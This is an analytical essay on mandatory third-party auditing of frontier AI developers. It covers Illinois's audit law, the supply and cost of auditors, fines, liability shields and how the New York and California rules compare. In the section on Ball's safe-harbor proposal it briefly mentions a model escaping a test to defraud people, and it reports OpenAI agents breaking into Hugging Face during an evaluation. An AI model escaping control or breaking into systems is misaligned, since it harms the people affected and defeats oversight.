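On the first day, an accountant could match Northmere's test logs with its release dates, but might not notice that staff had run the hacking test with the model's tools switched off. In an opinion piece in The Korea Times, James and Chase Malackowski argue that accounting firms will easily hire people who would notice. They think it will be harder to fit those people's knowledge into an auditing method that meets professional standards. The Malackowskis founded an AI assurance company, so they may one day compete with these firms.

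Specialist evaluators mostly test models and rarely certify that a company kept its promises. They are also small. Brundage and colleagues put METR at roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research at 15 to 20. Both have probably grown since, but at that size, Apollo's six-person team embedded at OpenAI would have been at least 30% of Apollo's staff.

Many evaluators also have research ties with developers. According to the Malackowskis, Illinois law bars an auditor that shares a financial interest with the developer. They write that it forbids these research ties, but that overstates the law, because unpaid research access doesn't necessarily create a financial interest.

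Funding is another weakness. Most of these evaluators are nonprofits that depend on donations and payments from developers. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that "you need a viable business model for this".

Security firms already test developers' networks and write SOC 2 reports on their controls. This trade is mature, but its methods for protecting model weights and finding attacks that work only on AI systems are much less mature.

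The newcomers include the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), where Miles Brundage works. AVERI helped found the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations that has been developing shared standards since December 2025. Developing audit methods is useful, but someone else may still have to sign the report on a specific company and take responsibility for it.

The UK AI Security Institute is larger than METR and Apollo combined, with over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. But it works for the British government and competes with private auditors for the same experts.

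The practical answer for 2028 is a mixed team. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a large professional firm could hire specialists as subcontractors or form a consortium with them, with one lead auditor responsible for the whole audit. The lead auditor might sign conclusions they don't understand, so the specialists should sign their own parts of the report, and the lead auditor should have to explain any change to those parts.

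### How many developers will need an auditor

The Illinois thresholds probably cover only a handful of developers today, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, a client note from the law firm Shumaker. Crowell & Moring point out that the law applies to any developer whose models people in Illinois can use, wherever the developer is based. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are obvious candidates, and six developers is a reasonable working figure.

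Forecasts of demand count models rather than companies. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extrapolates trends in investment, chip prices and the number of notable models to estimate how many models will exceed 10^26 operations. The last column below is a rough estimate of the number of developers, added to Epoch AI's figures. It divides the average number of new models a year between 2027 and 2030 by four, assuming that each developer trains as many as Northmere releases.

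| Scenario | Models by 2027 | Models by 2030 | Developers implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | about 10 | 61 | 4 |
| Median | about 30 | 235 | 17 |
| Aggressive | about 80 | 528 | 37 |

The method is rough, since its conservative scenario implies fewer developers than there probably are now. Some developers will have less than $500 million in revenue and so won't need an audit. But Epoch AI left out unannounced models, and a developer that trains only one large model a year needs an auditor as much as one that trains four. A state planning for 2030 should prepare for about 17 audits a year, though there could be twice as many.

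### How many auditors that would take

The table below compares two kinds of audit. In a check of procedures, which is close to what Illinois requires, the team compares the developer's records with its promises, interviews staff and tests the main controls. In a deeper audit, the team also repeats the developer's tests, attacks the safeguards and examines how the whole company manages risk. All the table's numbers are assumptions.

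| Assumption | Check of procedures | Deeper audit |
|---|---|---|
| Audits per developer each year | 1 | 1 |
| People per audit | 8 | 20 |
| Frontier AI specialists among them | 2 | 10 |
| Weeks each person spends on the audit | 12 | 30 |
| Weeks a year each person can spend on audits | 32 | 32 |

The remaining weeks in the year go to holidays, training, developing methods and finding clients. For six developers, a check of procedures takes 6 × 8 × 12 = 576 person-weeks, or 18 full-time auditors at 32 weeks each. The deeper audit takes 6 × 20 × 30 = 3,600 person-weeks, or about 113 auditors.

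| Developers | Auditors for a check of procedures (specialists) | Auditors for a deeper audit (specialists) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 18 (5) | 113 (56) |
| 17 | 51 (13) | 319 (159) |
| 37 | 111 (28) | 694 (347) |

Five specialists should be easy to find. Finding 56 would be harder, because that is about as many people as METR and Apollo Research together employed in early 2026, and those people already have other work. Deeper audits of 17 developers would need a large part of the world's current supply of specialists, including those who work for governments. Illinois can therefore probably get the audits it has asked for, but a state that required deep audits of every developer in 2028 would get some bad ones.

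The least certain assumption is the size of the team. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell, who works for a security company, as saying that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He was talking about METR's embedded team at Anthropic, which he expects to spend most of its time keeping up with the documents. His objection is strong against a deep audit but weaker against a check of procedures, since even a small team can find out that a test ended three days late.

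Timing could make the shortage worse. If all six developers have their procedures checked in the same 12 weeks after the end of the year, they will need 48 auditors at once instead of 18 spread over the year. The Illinois act doesn't fix the audit period, so developers could avoid this by ending their audit years in different months.

Demand will also begin before 2028. Some developers may hold a trial audit first, as Levi and colleagues advise. In September 2026, President Trump proposed a voluntary accord that encourages AI companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Trial audits would give new auditors practice, but embedded assessments could keep the best specialists busy elsewhere.

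### What an audit might cost

Brundage and colleagues estimate the cost of audits at their assurance levels, though they call the figures highly uncertain. An AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and an AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit several million dollars a year.

The capacity calculation gives similar figures. If we also assume that a week of one auditor's time costs $8,000, the check of procedures costs $768,000 and the deeper audit costs $4.8 million.

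These fees are small for developers, but they add up to a very small market. Six checks of procedures would earn auditors a combined $4.6 million a year. Enron alone paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting.

Supervising auditors could cost more than the audits themselves. According to the Senate Committee on Appropriations, California expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year on an earlier version of its auditor register, to build and staff a public enrollment and complaints system and coordinate enforcement. The comparison is a little unfair because the register covers audits of every kind of AI system, but the expense is a good reason for states with only a few frontier audits to share a register.

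### What happens when there are only a few clients

Other professions often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence when it provides more than 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. Even an auditor that worked for all six developers, charged them equally and had no other work would get about 17% of its fees from each, which is above both limits. Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier AI may need a higher limit, or auditors that also do other kinds of work.

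A large accounting firm can easily meet a limit on the share of its income that comes from one client, because it has thousands of others. So a strict limit could push out the specialists and leave the firms that know least about models. A specialist could earn part of its income by auditing other AI systems, such as those hospitals use. An auditor without other income is in a weak position to bargain. The developer can push the fee down, and the auditor's easiest way to save money is to check fewer records.

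**Fixed costs.** An auditor that holds developers' secrets needs secure rooms, isolated computers and background checks on staff. Suppose these cost $2 million a year, however many audits it does. If the auditor has one client, they add $2 million to a check of procedures that otherwise costs $768,000, but if it has six, they add about $333,000 to each audit.

This gives the largest auditor a big advantage on price. A new firm would have to charge more than its rival or lose money until it had several clients. A state could reduce this advantage by paying for one secure site that any qualified auditor could rent. The site would need very good protection, because a single break-in could expose several developers' secrets. Developers can also let auditors read the most sensitive material on the developers' premises, as Illinois allows.

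**Concentration.** A few large organizations dominate product testing because they can spread equipment and accreditation costs over many kinds of product, though new laboratories open every year to deal with unusual ones. The large organizations tend to be competent, since they do the same work often. But if one auditor dominated frontier AI, it could raise its prices, and a blind spot in its method would affect every developer.

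An auditor with few competitors would be hard to punish. Scholl argues in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that governments have deliberately avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. He adds that the accountants for the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of only $745,000. If Illinois had two frontier auditors and banned one, half the developers might have no lawful way to get their next audit. A regulator should therefore be able to remove a lead auditor without closing the firm, and to hand the firm's working papers to a replacement.

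More competition among auditors would not necessarily improve the quality of audits. Scholl's main example is the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid them to rate packages of loans, and if one agency refused the top rating, the bank could go to another. A dozen frontier auditors could also compete by being lenient if developers are free to choose their own auditor.

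**Insurance.** A single catastrophe of the kind these audits are meant to prevent could cause more than $1 billion in damage. An auditor earning $4.6 million a year would need more than 200 years to earn that much. Insurers have no claims history from which to calculate a premium. A developer might also sue over a bad report that hurt its share price.

Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors may respond by refusing to audit the most dangerous systems, where an outside check is most valuable. Others may accept the work but fill their reports with cautious wording. Insurance costs will raise fees, and small specialists may only be able to work as subcontractors to large insured firms.

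A legal "safe harbor", which protects auditors from lawsuits if they follow accepted practice, would help. But lawmakers would have to ensure that the victims of a disaster still had somebody to sue. A protected auditor should still be liable for fraud or for ignoring evidence, and the developer should remain liable for its own conduct. Such a law would also have to refer to an accepted practice, which frontier auditing doesn't have yet.

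### How earlier assurance trades formed

The Malackowskis describe a sequence in which a technology arrives, people learn to measure it, a profession forms around the measurement, and the market comes to trust the results. They say this sequence "never varies", but their own three examples are less uniform.

In 1894, an insurance investigator opened the Chicago laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, to test electrical products that were setting buildings on fire. Insurers had an interest in this testing because they paid for the damage. The UL mark now goes on about 22 billion products a year. Insurers that cover AI could pay for inspections for the same reason, but some have begun to exclude harm from AI from their policies, which leaves them little reason to do so.

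Grain traders in Chicago once created demand for inspection. Farmers brought in wagonloads of grain of uneven quality, and buyers had to look at each load and trust the seller about what they couldn't see. The Chicago Board of Trade defined grades so that a receipt meant the same thing to everyone. This worked because people could agree on what good wheat looked like, but nobody has agreed on grades for the safety of a frontier model.

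Company auditing owes more to the law. The trade grew up in the 19th century as investors sent money abroad, notably to American railroads, and the Securities Acts of 1933 and 1934 later gave it a guaranteed market. The Malackowskis credit those acts with building the profession, but it was already decades old when they passed.

Detailed standards came later, after a scandal. In 1938, it emerged that McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, had reported about $19 million of assets that didn't exist. Its auditors had relied on paperwork and had not visited the warehouses to check the stock. Within a year, the American accounting profession had made such visits normal practice, and in 1948 its members adopted a set of "generally accepted auditing standards". Illinois uses the same phrase for frontier AI, but AI auditors have not had a comparable period in which to write such standards.

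### Should the mandate or the standards come first?

Opponents of AB 1405, including the California Chamber of Commerce, argued that a compulsory audit should wait for standards and qualified auditors. Otherwise, they said, companies would pay for inconsistent audits that could damage trust in auditing. The California Board of Accountancy also expected large differences in how auditors worked and what they charged. The Chamber represents businesses that might have to pay for audits, and the board was protecting its own jurisdiction, but Europe's experience with online platforms suggests the worry about inconsistency is reasonable.

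In *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, a paper on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, Soder and Oueslati (2025) argue the opposite, that a firm requirement gives new evaluators the confidence to enter the market. A developer would be exempt only if it couldn't find a qualified assessor in a four-week search. The final code contains a similar exception, according to Brundage and colleagues.

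The exception is sensible, but a developer that doesn't want an assessor may not search very hard. It could offer a low fee or demand experience that nobody has. A regulator should confirm that the search was genuine, publish the exemption and make it expire after a few months.

American states are taking different first steps toward third-party AI audits. Illinois began with a mandate, California with rules for auditors, and Virginia with a study. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes Virginia's 2026 law, which directs a state commission to recommend how to license AI auditors. The recommendations could lead to a bill in early 2027.

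It is better to begin with a mandate limited to checking procedures, because few people will train for a trade with no customers. Deeper requirements can follow when there are more specialists. Poor early habits could become accepted practice, so the state should compare the first year's reports and publish common definitions before the second year's audits begin.

### Training people to do it

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) estimates that 524 UK companies offer AI assurance, which means measuring and reporting how trustworthy an AI system is. They employ about 12,500 people and added £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. These figures are a poor guide to the supply of frontier auditors, because they include many other services, such as checking an employer's hiring software for bias. Independent third-party firms are only a small part of the total.

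British assurance firms told the government that they had trouble finding staff with the right mix of skills. Research with the Alan Turing Institute found that firms mostly train auditors themselves, because outside courses are expensive and of little practical use. There is also no clear route into the job.

The government considered three ways to raise quality:

- certify or register individual professionals;
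- certify the processes that they use, such as a bias audit;
- accredit whole firms.

It chose to begin with individuals. Certifying a process can be slow (a comparable cybersecurity scheme takes six months to a year on average) and can suggest that experts agree on a method when they don't. Accrediting firms would be difficult because there are so few standards to judge them against.

Even professional certification will have to wait. The government planned a consortium that would spend its first year on a voluntary code of ethics, a description of the necessary skills and a list of the information that different assurance services need. Certification or registration could follow, perhaps starting with auditors. A separate £11 million fund supports new assurance methods for highly capable AI. The plan is careful but too slow to supply many auditors for Illinois in 2028, and it doesn't require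 anyone to buy an audit.

In *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), from the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, studied the same problem by interviewing 15 people with experience of AI auditing, model evaluation, technical standards or training.

The interviewees broadly agreed that the work requires technical knowledge, an understanding of law and experience of risk management. They thought one person was unlikely to have deep expertise in all three, and preferred a team of specialists to several generalists. They disagreed about what an audit is. People from finance wanted to reserve the word for a precisely defined job, while others used it for any service they sold.

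The interviewees also had mixed views on standards and certification. A standard can make audits more consistent, but some had seen standards limit what an auditor looked at. Many wanted certification but disagreed on who should provide it, and some doubted that it would make assurance much more effective. Fifteen interviews can show what people in a trade disagree about, but not how common each view is or whether certified auditors do better work. Several interviewees would also benefit if auditing became a recognized profession.

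Groves and colleagues recommend certification in separate tracks. This would suit frontier AI well because a biologist who grades answers about pathogens doesn't need to know how to inspect a data center. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose a basic qualification, plus additional ones in subjects such as biosecurity and information security. People without the basic qualification could still do limited technical work under supervision.

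Universities may be the fastest source of such people. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving professors, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students some extra training and paying them to work on audits. A doctoral student in microbiology could spend three weeks checking the stored answers from Northmere's biological weapons test. The rules on negotiating for a job with the developer during an audit should also apply to students, since they look for jobs too.

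## Deciding what follows from the result: publication, fines and lawsuits

Auditors can only report a failure, and somebody else has to act on it. In Illinois, a bad report doesn't stop a developer from releasing its next model or require it to follow the auditor's recommendations. Some federal bills would let the government block a dangerous model, but the Illinois act relies on publicity, fines and how customers, investors and courts respond to the report.

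### What the public and the state can read

Northmere must publish a summary and a redacted copy of Kessler's report, including the part about the late hacking test. It would have to do the same if she had concluded that Northmere did not substantially comply. The act makes no exception for a report that the developer disputes.

The developer does the redacting, but the Illinois General Assembly allows redactions only where necessary to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. Northmere could properly black out the questions in the hacking test, because a criminal could learn from them. A less candid company might also black out the test's end date and cite cybersecurity. That would break the rules, but an outsider would have trouble telling it from an honest redaction.

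State officials would have nearly as much trouble seeing the full report. They can ask for it, but the developer may redact their copy on the same grounds, and DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to an unredacted copy. Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state emergency management agency or the attorney general from public-records requests, so the drafters evidently expected officials to obtain some. A developer might volunteer its report, or a court might order the developer to produce it during a lawsuit, but officials most need to read the redacted passages before they decide whether to sue.

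The auditor can't easily warn outsiders that a developer's redactions hide something important. The act lets a developer bind its auditor to confidentiality, and the whistleblower section appears to protect only the developer's own safety staff. The audit contract should therefore let the auditor publish a sentence on whether the redactions hide anything that matters to the conclusions, as METR has done in its own reviews.

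Legislators could also let a few officials read the full report at the developer's offices. Those officials would need enough expertise to understand it. The agency charges large developers for the cost of administering the act, which could plausibly include the salaries of one or two specialists.

### One fine for skipping the audit, another for breaking the framework

Only the attorney general can seek the act's main penalties, and only by suing. The agency itself can impose fines only for problems with the yearly disclosure statement, for example $1,000 for each day it is missing. In a suit, the penalty depends on how severe the violation was, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York has the same two limits, according to DLA Piper, while California has no higher limit for repeat violations.

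A developer can be fined for not having an audit or for not following its framework, and a bad audit report affects these two fines very differently.

| | No audit | Broken framework |
|---|---|---|
| What the attorney general must prove | The developer did not have a qualified, independent third party perform the audit | The developer did not do something that its framework promised |
| Likely evidence | No published report, or proof that the auditor had a stake in the developer | The deviations in the report, with the records behind them |
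| Effect of a bad report | It helps the developer, by showing that an audit took place | It helps the attorney general |
| Northmere | No violation | A violation in August |

The attorney general could begin a case about the framework by comparing two public documents. In the framework, Northmere promises to finish every test before release, and Kessler's report gives the date the hacking test ended. The report alone might not persuade a judge, so the attorney general would also ask for the test log and the customer access log, and might call Kessler to explain how she matched them. Her conclusion that Northmere "substantially complied" would not prevent a fine, but it could help Northmere argue for a small one.

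Northmere could face a second charge because its transparency report wrongly stated that all the tests were complete. If the good-faith exemption didn't apply, the attorney general could seek penalties for both the late test and the false statement. The act doesn't specify whether a second violation from the same episode counts as a "subsequent" one, so the most Northmere could owe is either $2 million or $4 million.

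These penalties apply only to large developers. An auditor who knowingly signed a false report would owe no penalty under this act, but the client might, for failing to get a proper audit.

Using audit reports as evidence gives a developer a reason to dispute every line of a draft and to keep its own internal reviews vague, because each honest finding may lead to a fine. The attorney general could reduce this problem by announcing that fines will be much lower for failures that a developer finds, discloses and repairs on its own. The act allows such a policy because the size of a fine depends on severity.

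### How large the fines are

Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter. That is about $128,000 a minute, so a $1 million fine equals about eight minutes of revenue and a $3 million fine about 23 minutes. A developer at the Illinois threshold of $500 million in annual revenue would take between 17 and 18 hours to bring in $1 million.

A company can also gain far more than the fine by breaking its promise. Suppose a developer with Anthropic's revenue has a new model that will raise sales by 1%. Releasing it three days early, before a test is finished, brings in about $5.5 million extra.

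The fine for skipping an audit looks more reasonable when compared with the price of an audit. If a check of procedures costs $768,000, as estimated earlier, a developer saves money by skipping it the first time only if the chance of paying the full $1 million fine is below about 77%. In later years, when the maximum fine is $3 million, the chance would have to be below about 26%. Few companies would take that risk, since anyone can see that a report is missing from a developer's website. But a deeper audit, at an estimated $4.8 million, costs more than even the higher fine.

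Legislators could fix this by setting the maximum fine as a share of revenue, though the maximum matters less if nobody enforces the rule. The European Union's Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, or about $4 billion for a company that earns $17 billion a quarter.

### What happened in New York City

New York City has tried an audit mandate with small fines and little enforcement. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people must have an independent auditor check the tools for race and sex bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell job applicants about the tools. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and the city has relied mainly on complaints to find violations.

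For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants. The students found audit reports from only 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices from only 13.

The other 373 didn't necessarily break the law. Some probably didn't use such tools. Others may have decided that the law didn't apply to theirs, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is exempt or ignoring the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

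Nearly all the audits that researchers found had results better than a common warning level for discrimination. One possible reason is that employers with worse results chose not to publish them, perhaps by deciding that the law didn't cover their tool after all. If so, the published audits make hiring software look fairer than it is.

Illinois should do better on both counts. It has only a handful of developers to watch, each of which must file a disclosure statement, and the agency publishes a list of those that have filed. A journalist could compare that list with the published audit reports in an afternoon. A developer that meets the thresholds for computing power and revenue also can't avoid publishing a bad report by deciding that its model is exempt.

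But Illinois leaves developers some of the same discretion within the audit. They set their own danger thresholds, decide which updates are substantial enough to need a new transparency report, and choose what to redact. The state could therefore receive an audit report from every developer and still learn little.

### Customers, insurers, investors and victims

Because the fines are so small, a bad report may hurt a developer more through other people's reactions than through the fine itself. Large customers have the most immediate power. A bank that runs its customer service on Northmere's models could negotiate a contract that lets it leave after an adverse audit, or withhold payment until Northmere repairs a failed control. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expects developers to depend heavily on their reputations when they sell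 to companies, especially in regulated industries. He thinks a government-backed certificate could matter to them far more than an ordinary fine.

That is plausible but untested for frontier AI, and X's response to its negative European audit is a reason to doubt it. Customers may also have few alternatives if only three or four companies sell a model good enough for their purpose and audits have found deviations at all of them.

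Insurers that still cover harm from AI could ask for the report before setting a premium, and charge less after a clean one.

Investors might read a bad report as a warning of lawsuits to come. They might also sue if the audit contradicted what executives had said about the company's safety practices. The Illinois act would not give them any new right to sue. Its definition of property damage excludes a fall in share value, so a stock market loss can't make an incident a catastrophe under the act.

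The act gives victims no new right to sue either, but it doesn't change their existing rights. Suppose criminals used Northmere's August model to break into a hospital's computers on August 16, during the three days when the hacking test was unfinished. The hospital could sue for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care, and use Kessler's report to show that Northmere had not taken the care it promised. The hospital would still have to show that this lapse caused the harm. Northmere would answer that the test's final result was below its danger threshold, so it would have released the model anyway.

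A serious lawsuit could cost a developer far more than $3 million. A legislature can also trade away the prospect of such lawsuits.

### Legal protection in return for a voluntary audit

Ball proposes to reward developers for accepting an audit instead of punishing them for avoiding one. The reward is protection from tort suits, in which an injured person seeks compensation for another's wrongful act. The plan would work as follows:

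1. A legislature creates a public commission that licenses private bodies to write safety standards and certify developers. To get a license, a body must show technical and legal skill and independence from the industry.
2. A developer can apply to one of these bodies for a certificate, or stay out and live with ordinary law.
3. The private body audits each of its developers once a year against its own standards.
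4. While it holds a certificate, the developer has a "safe harbor", so that people injured by someone else's misuse of its model can't win a tort suit against it.
5. The developer loses this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the private body withdraws the certificate.
6. The commission periodically audits the private bodies and decides whether to renew their licenses.
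7. It can also revoke the license of a body that was negligent, for example by ignoring a developer's violations.

The safe harbor covers misuse by others, but not harm from the developer's own use of its models. Ball's example of such harm is a model that escapes from a test and defrauds people. The safe harbor would therefore probably not have protected OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's own agents carried it out during an evaluation.

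Ball mainly argues that AI is becoming a basic technology like electricity or the telephone. If a swindler cheats thousands of people by telephone, they can't sue the telephone company. Negligence also depends on whether a company could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and Ball thinks this test doesn't work for a product as general as intelligence, because almost any misuse is foreseeable. Judges and juries with no special knowledge would end up writing the first safety standards, one unusual case at a time. They would also tend to hold developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, to an impossible standard, since a developer that keeps its model private can always add more safeguards.

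Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate people. By Ball's figures, about half of the money paid in American tort cases reaches the victims, compared with about 85% in the federal program for people injured by vaccines. But that program pays victims from a fund, and Ball's plan has none. The hospital in the example would get nothing from Northmere and would have to find the criminals to seek compensation.

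The private bodies would compete for developers. Ball wants this because competition could keep costs down, encourage new auditing methods and let some bodies specialize, for instance in open-weight models. The danger is that developers would all go to the most lenient body.

His answer is to punish the whole group. If a badly supervised developer causes a major harm, the commission can revoke the license of the body that certified it, and every other developer certified by that body loses its protection too. This would give a careful company a reason to avoid a lenient body, however cheap. To keep the bodies independent, he suggests making their staff sell any shares in AI companies, keeping people who recently worked in the industry off their boards, and limiting the proportion of staff with industry experience.

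Ball calls group punishment a blunt instrument, but he doesn't resolve the problem that a commission might not dare to use it. If one lenient body certified most of the industry, revoking its license would expose nearly every major developer to lawsuits at once, and developers would know that the commission might hold back. The penalty also comes only after a serious failure. Regularly re-checking a sample of certificates would catch a lenient body earlier.

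He is open to a smaller reward, such as a safe harbor that covers only incidents with less than $500 million in property damage. Above that limit, the court could start by presuming that the developer took reasonable care, or the developer could have no protection. The full safe harbor would then not cover a catastrophe that did more than $1 billion in damage, the threshold in the Illinois definition.

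### How California gave up the shield

In 2025, Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813, a bill based on the same idea and sponsored by Fathom, an organization where Ball was a fellow. His office announced that developers with a certificate would be eligible for "certain legal protections". The private certifiers, then called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, were later renamed independent verification organizations (IVOs). The bill no longer included the legal protections when it became law.

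The table shows how the hospital's suit would have fared under each version if one of these organizations had certified or audited Northmere's August model.

| Version | Effect on a lawsuit | The hospital's case |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | A certificate is a defense, except against claims of intentional misconduct | It fails, even if Northmere was careless |
| May 2025 | The court presumes that a certified developer took reasonable care, unless it sees evidence to the contrary | It can go ahead if the hospital produces such evidence, for instance the test log |
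| January 2026 | None listed | The ordinary rules of negligence apply |
| July 2026 onward | An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case | Both sides can use the audit, and the court decides how much it proves |

The first change came at a hearing in April 2025. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) records opposition to the shield from the Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent injured people, and from a coalition of three advocacy groups: the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, the Children's Advocacy Institute and TechEquity. The Consumer Attorneys argued that a developer could already tell a court it had followed a good standard, and they saw no reason why the victims of a bad standard should lose their case.

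The committee's staff were equally critical. They imagined a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not win a negligence suit against either the company or the developer. Staff also warned that a company might avoid looking for dangers in certified software, because knowing about them could make its conduct look intentional. Certifiers that competed for clients would be tempted to lower their standards.

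McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a presumption that covered only developers. This protection was weak because, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a plaintiff could overcome it with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. The committee said arguments over the presumption might complicate some trials, at a cost to the courts of about $10,500 a day.

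By January 2026 the presumption was no longer among the provisions listed in the Senate's floor analysis. It is unclear from the analysis who asked for its removal. The consumer lawyers and advocacy groups were still listed as opponents, as was TechNet, which now complained that the bill "lacks clear incentives". TechNet had also opposed the version with the full shield, so its complaint is not evidence that keeping the shield would have won its support.

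The final wording came in July. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists it among several amendments made in response to "stakeholder feedback", without naming the stakeholders. The public record therefore shows who opposed the original shield, but not who proposed the sentence that replaced it.

In the signed law, which GovBuddy reproduces, the sentence applies to an audit performed "in accordance with a standard identified under this chapter", so it will have little effect until the state identifies such standards. After that, Northmere could show a jury that it had passed an audit, and the hospital could respond with the page about the late test. Failing to meet a standard does not by itself make a developer liable.

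The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told legislators in August that the sentence could turn voluntary audits into "a de facto expectation", according to the Senate's final analysis. It has a point, because an injured person's lawyer will ask why a developer that could have had an audit chose not to. That is an advantage for anyone who wants more audits, because it gives developers a reason to have one without taking anything away from victims.

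California was right to drop the shield, at least for now. A legal shield is justified only if the audit behind it is reliable, and nobody yet knows how often frontier auditors will miss something important. A shield would be especially unwise for an audit like Illinois's, which mainly checks whether a developer follows its own framework, because the developer could then write the standard of care that protects it in court. A state could consider a presumption of reasonable care once it has its own minimum safety standards and several years of re-checks showing that auditors apply them honestly.

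## Meeting several states' audit rules at once

Northmere sells its models throughout the United States, so any state that regulates frontier AI can regulate Northmere. Critics call the result a patchwork, a word they use for three different problems:

- Duplicate work: a developer does the same job for several states, such as reporting one incident to three agencies.
- Differing definitions: a word like "deploy" covers different events in different states.
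- True conflict: a developer that obeys one state's law breaks another's.

Developers will start duplicating work on January 1, 2027, when the New York and Illinois laws take effect alongside California's. Some definitions also differ, mostly in small ways. Direct conflicts between the laws are only predicted so far. The same is true of duplicate audits, since only Illinois requires an audit.

### California, New York and Illinois compared

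| | California (SB 53) | New York (amended RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developers covered | Over 10^26 operations and over $500 million in revenue | Same | Same |
| What they must publish | Safety framework; transparency report with each new model | Same | Same, plus an audit summary and the redacted audit report |
| Yearly audit | No | No | Yes |
| Who may audit | From 2029, only registered auditors, for audits that AB 1405 covers | No rule | A competent outsider; neither side may have a financial interest in the other |
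| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 |
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit a year later |

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, according to CSIS. The Illinois General Assembly set a 72-hour deadline, though CSIS mistakenly lists 15 days for Illinois too. A developer can meet all the deadlines by reporting every incident to all three states within 72 hours, or within 24 hours when lives are in danger.

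Summaries of New York's law disagree about its thresholds because many describe an older text. An early version, S. 6953-A, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing to train, along with smaller models trained on their outputs. It defined a "large developer" as one that had spent more than $5 million on one such model and more than $100 million on all of them, with no revenue test.

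Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, after agreeing with legislators to replace much of it. She signed the replacement on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Summaries written between those dates may describe either the signed text or the agreed replacement. The amended text's thresholds, shown in the table, match California's.

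The remaining differences are easy to overlook. Suppose Northmere gives a university early access to a model for research. Illinois doesn't count this as deployment, because its act exempts access mainly for "researching, developing, or evaluating" a model. New York's amended act, the State Senate's *S. 8828*, exempts only developing and evaluating. California's exemption is similar, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). Northmere might owe a transparency report in those two states before the researchers get access, but not in Illinois until it releases the model more widely. It can avoid the problem by publishing early for all three states.

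Most other differences can be resolved the same way. New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles ten subjects, while Illinois omits "in detail" but requires machine-readable summaries in transparency reports. A detailed framework and machine-readable summaries satisfy both states. Northmere must also file an ownership statement every year in Illinois and every two years in New York, and pay a share of both agencies' costs. This is a nuisance, but one employee could do the filing.

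A true conflict between state rules would be most likely if one state required a developer to publish something that another state's law protected as secret. New York and Illinois have largely prevented this by letting developers redact whatever they must to comply with any federal or state law.

The state laws could still diverge. New York's AI office, part of the Department of Financial Services, can add reporting and publication requirements by regulation. Cities in New York could add rules too. Davis Wright Tremaine note that California and Illinois prevent local governments from regulating in this area, but New York's act doesn't address local regulation.

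### How New York lost its audit clause

S. 6953-A also contained an audit clause much like the one Illinois later adopted. A large developer would have had to hire a third party every year, and the lead auditor would have had to sign a report on any noncompliance and on the company's internal controls. The maximum fines were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, ten times today's amounts.

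The same version required a safety plan to be detailed enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it. Losing that requirement may have mattered as much as losing the audit, because an auditor can hardly check whether a developer has followed a vague plan.

Accounts differ on when the audit clause was removed. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights says that New York passed the requirement and dropped it in later negotiations. But the legislature passed S. 6953-B in June 2025, and a law firm's summary from that July mentions a yearly review of the safety plan and no audit. Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025) is that summary. The clause was probably removed before the vote rather than in the governor's negotiations that winter, though the summary is short and may have left it out.

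According to CSIS, California legislators amended SB 53 in July 2025 to require developers to hire an outside evaluator, but removed the requirement from the final text.

### The New York bills on third-party verifiers

Two pending bills with the same text would bring the audit back, calling the auditor a "third party verifier". Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026) on May 15, and New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026) followed on July 29.

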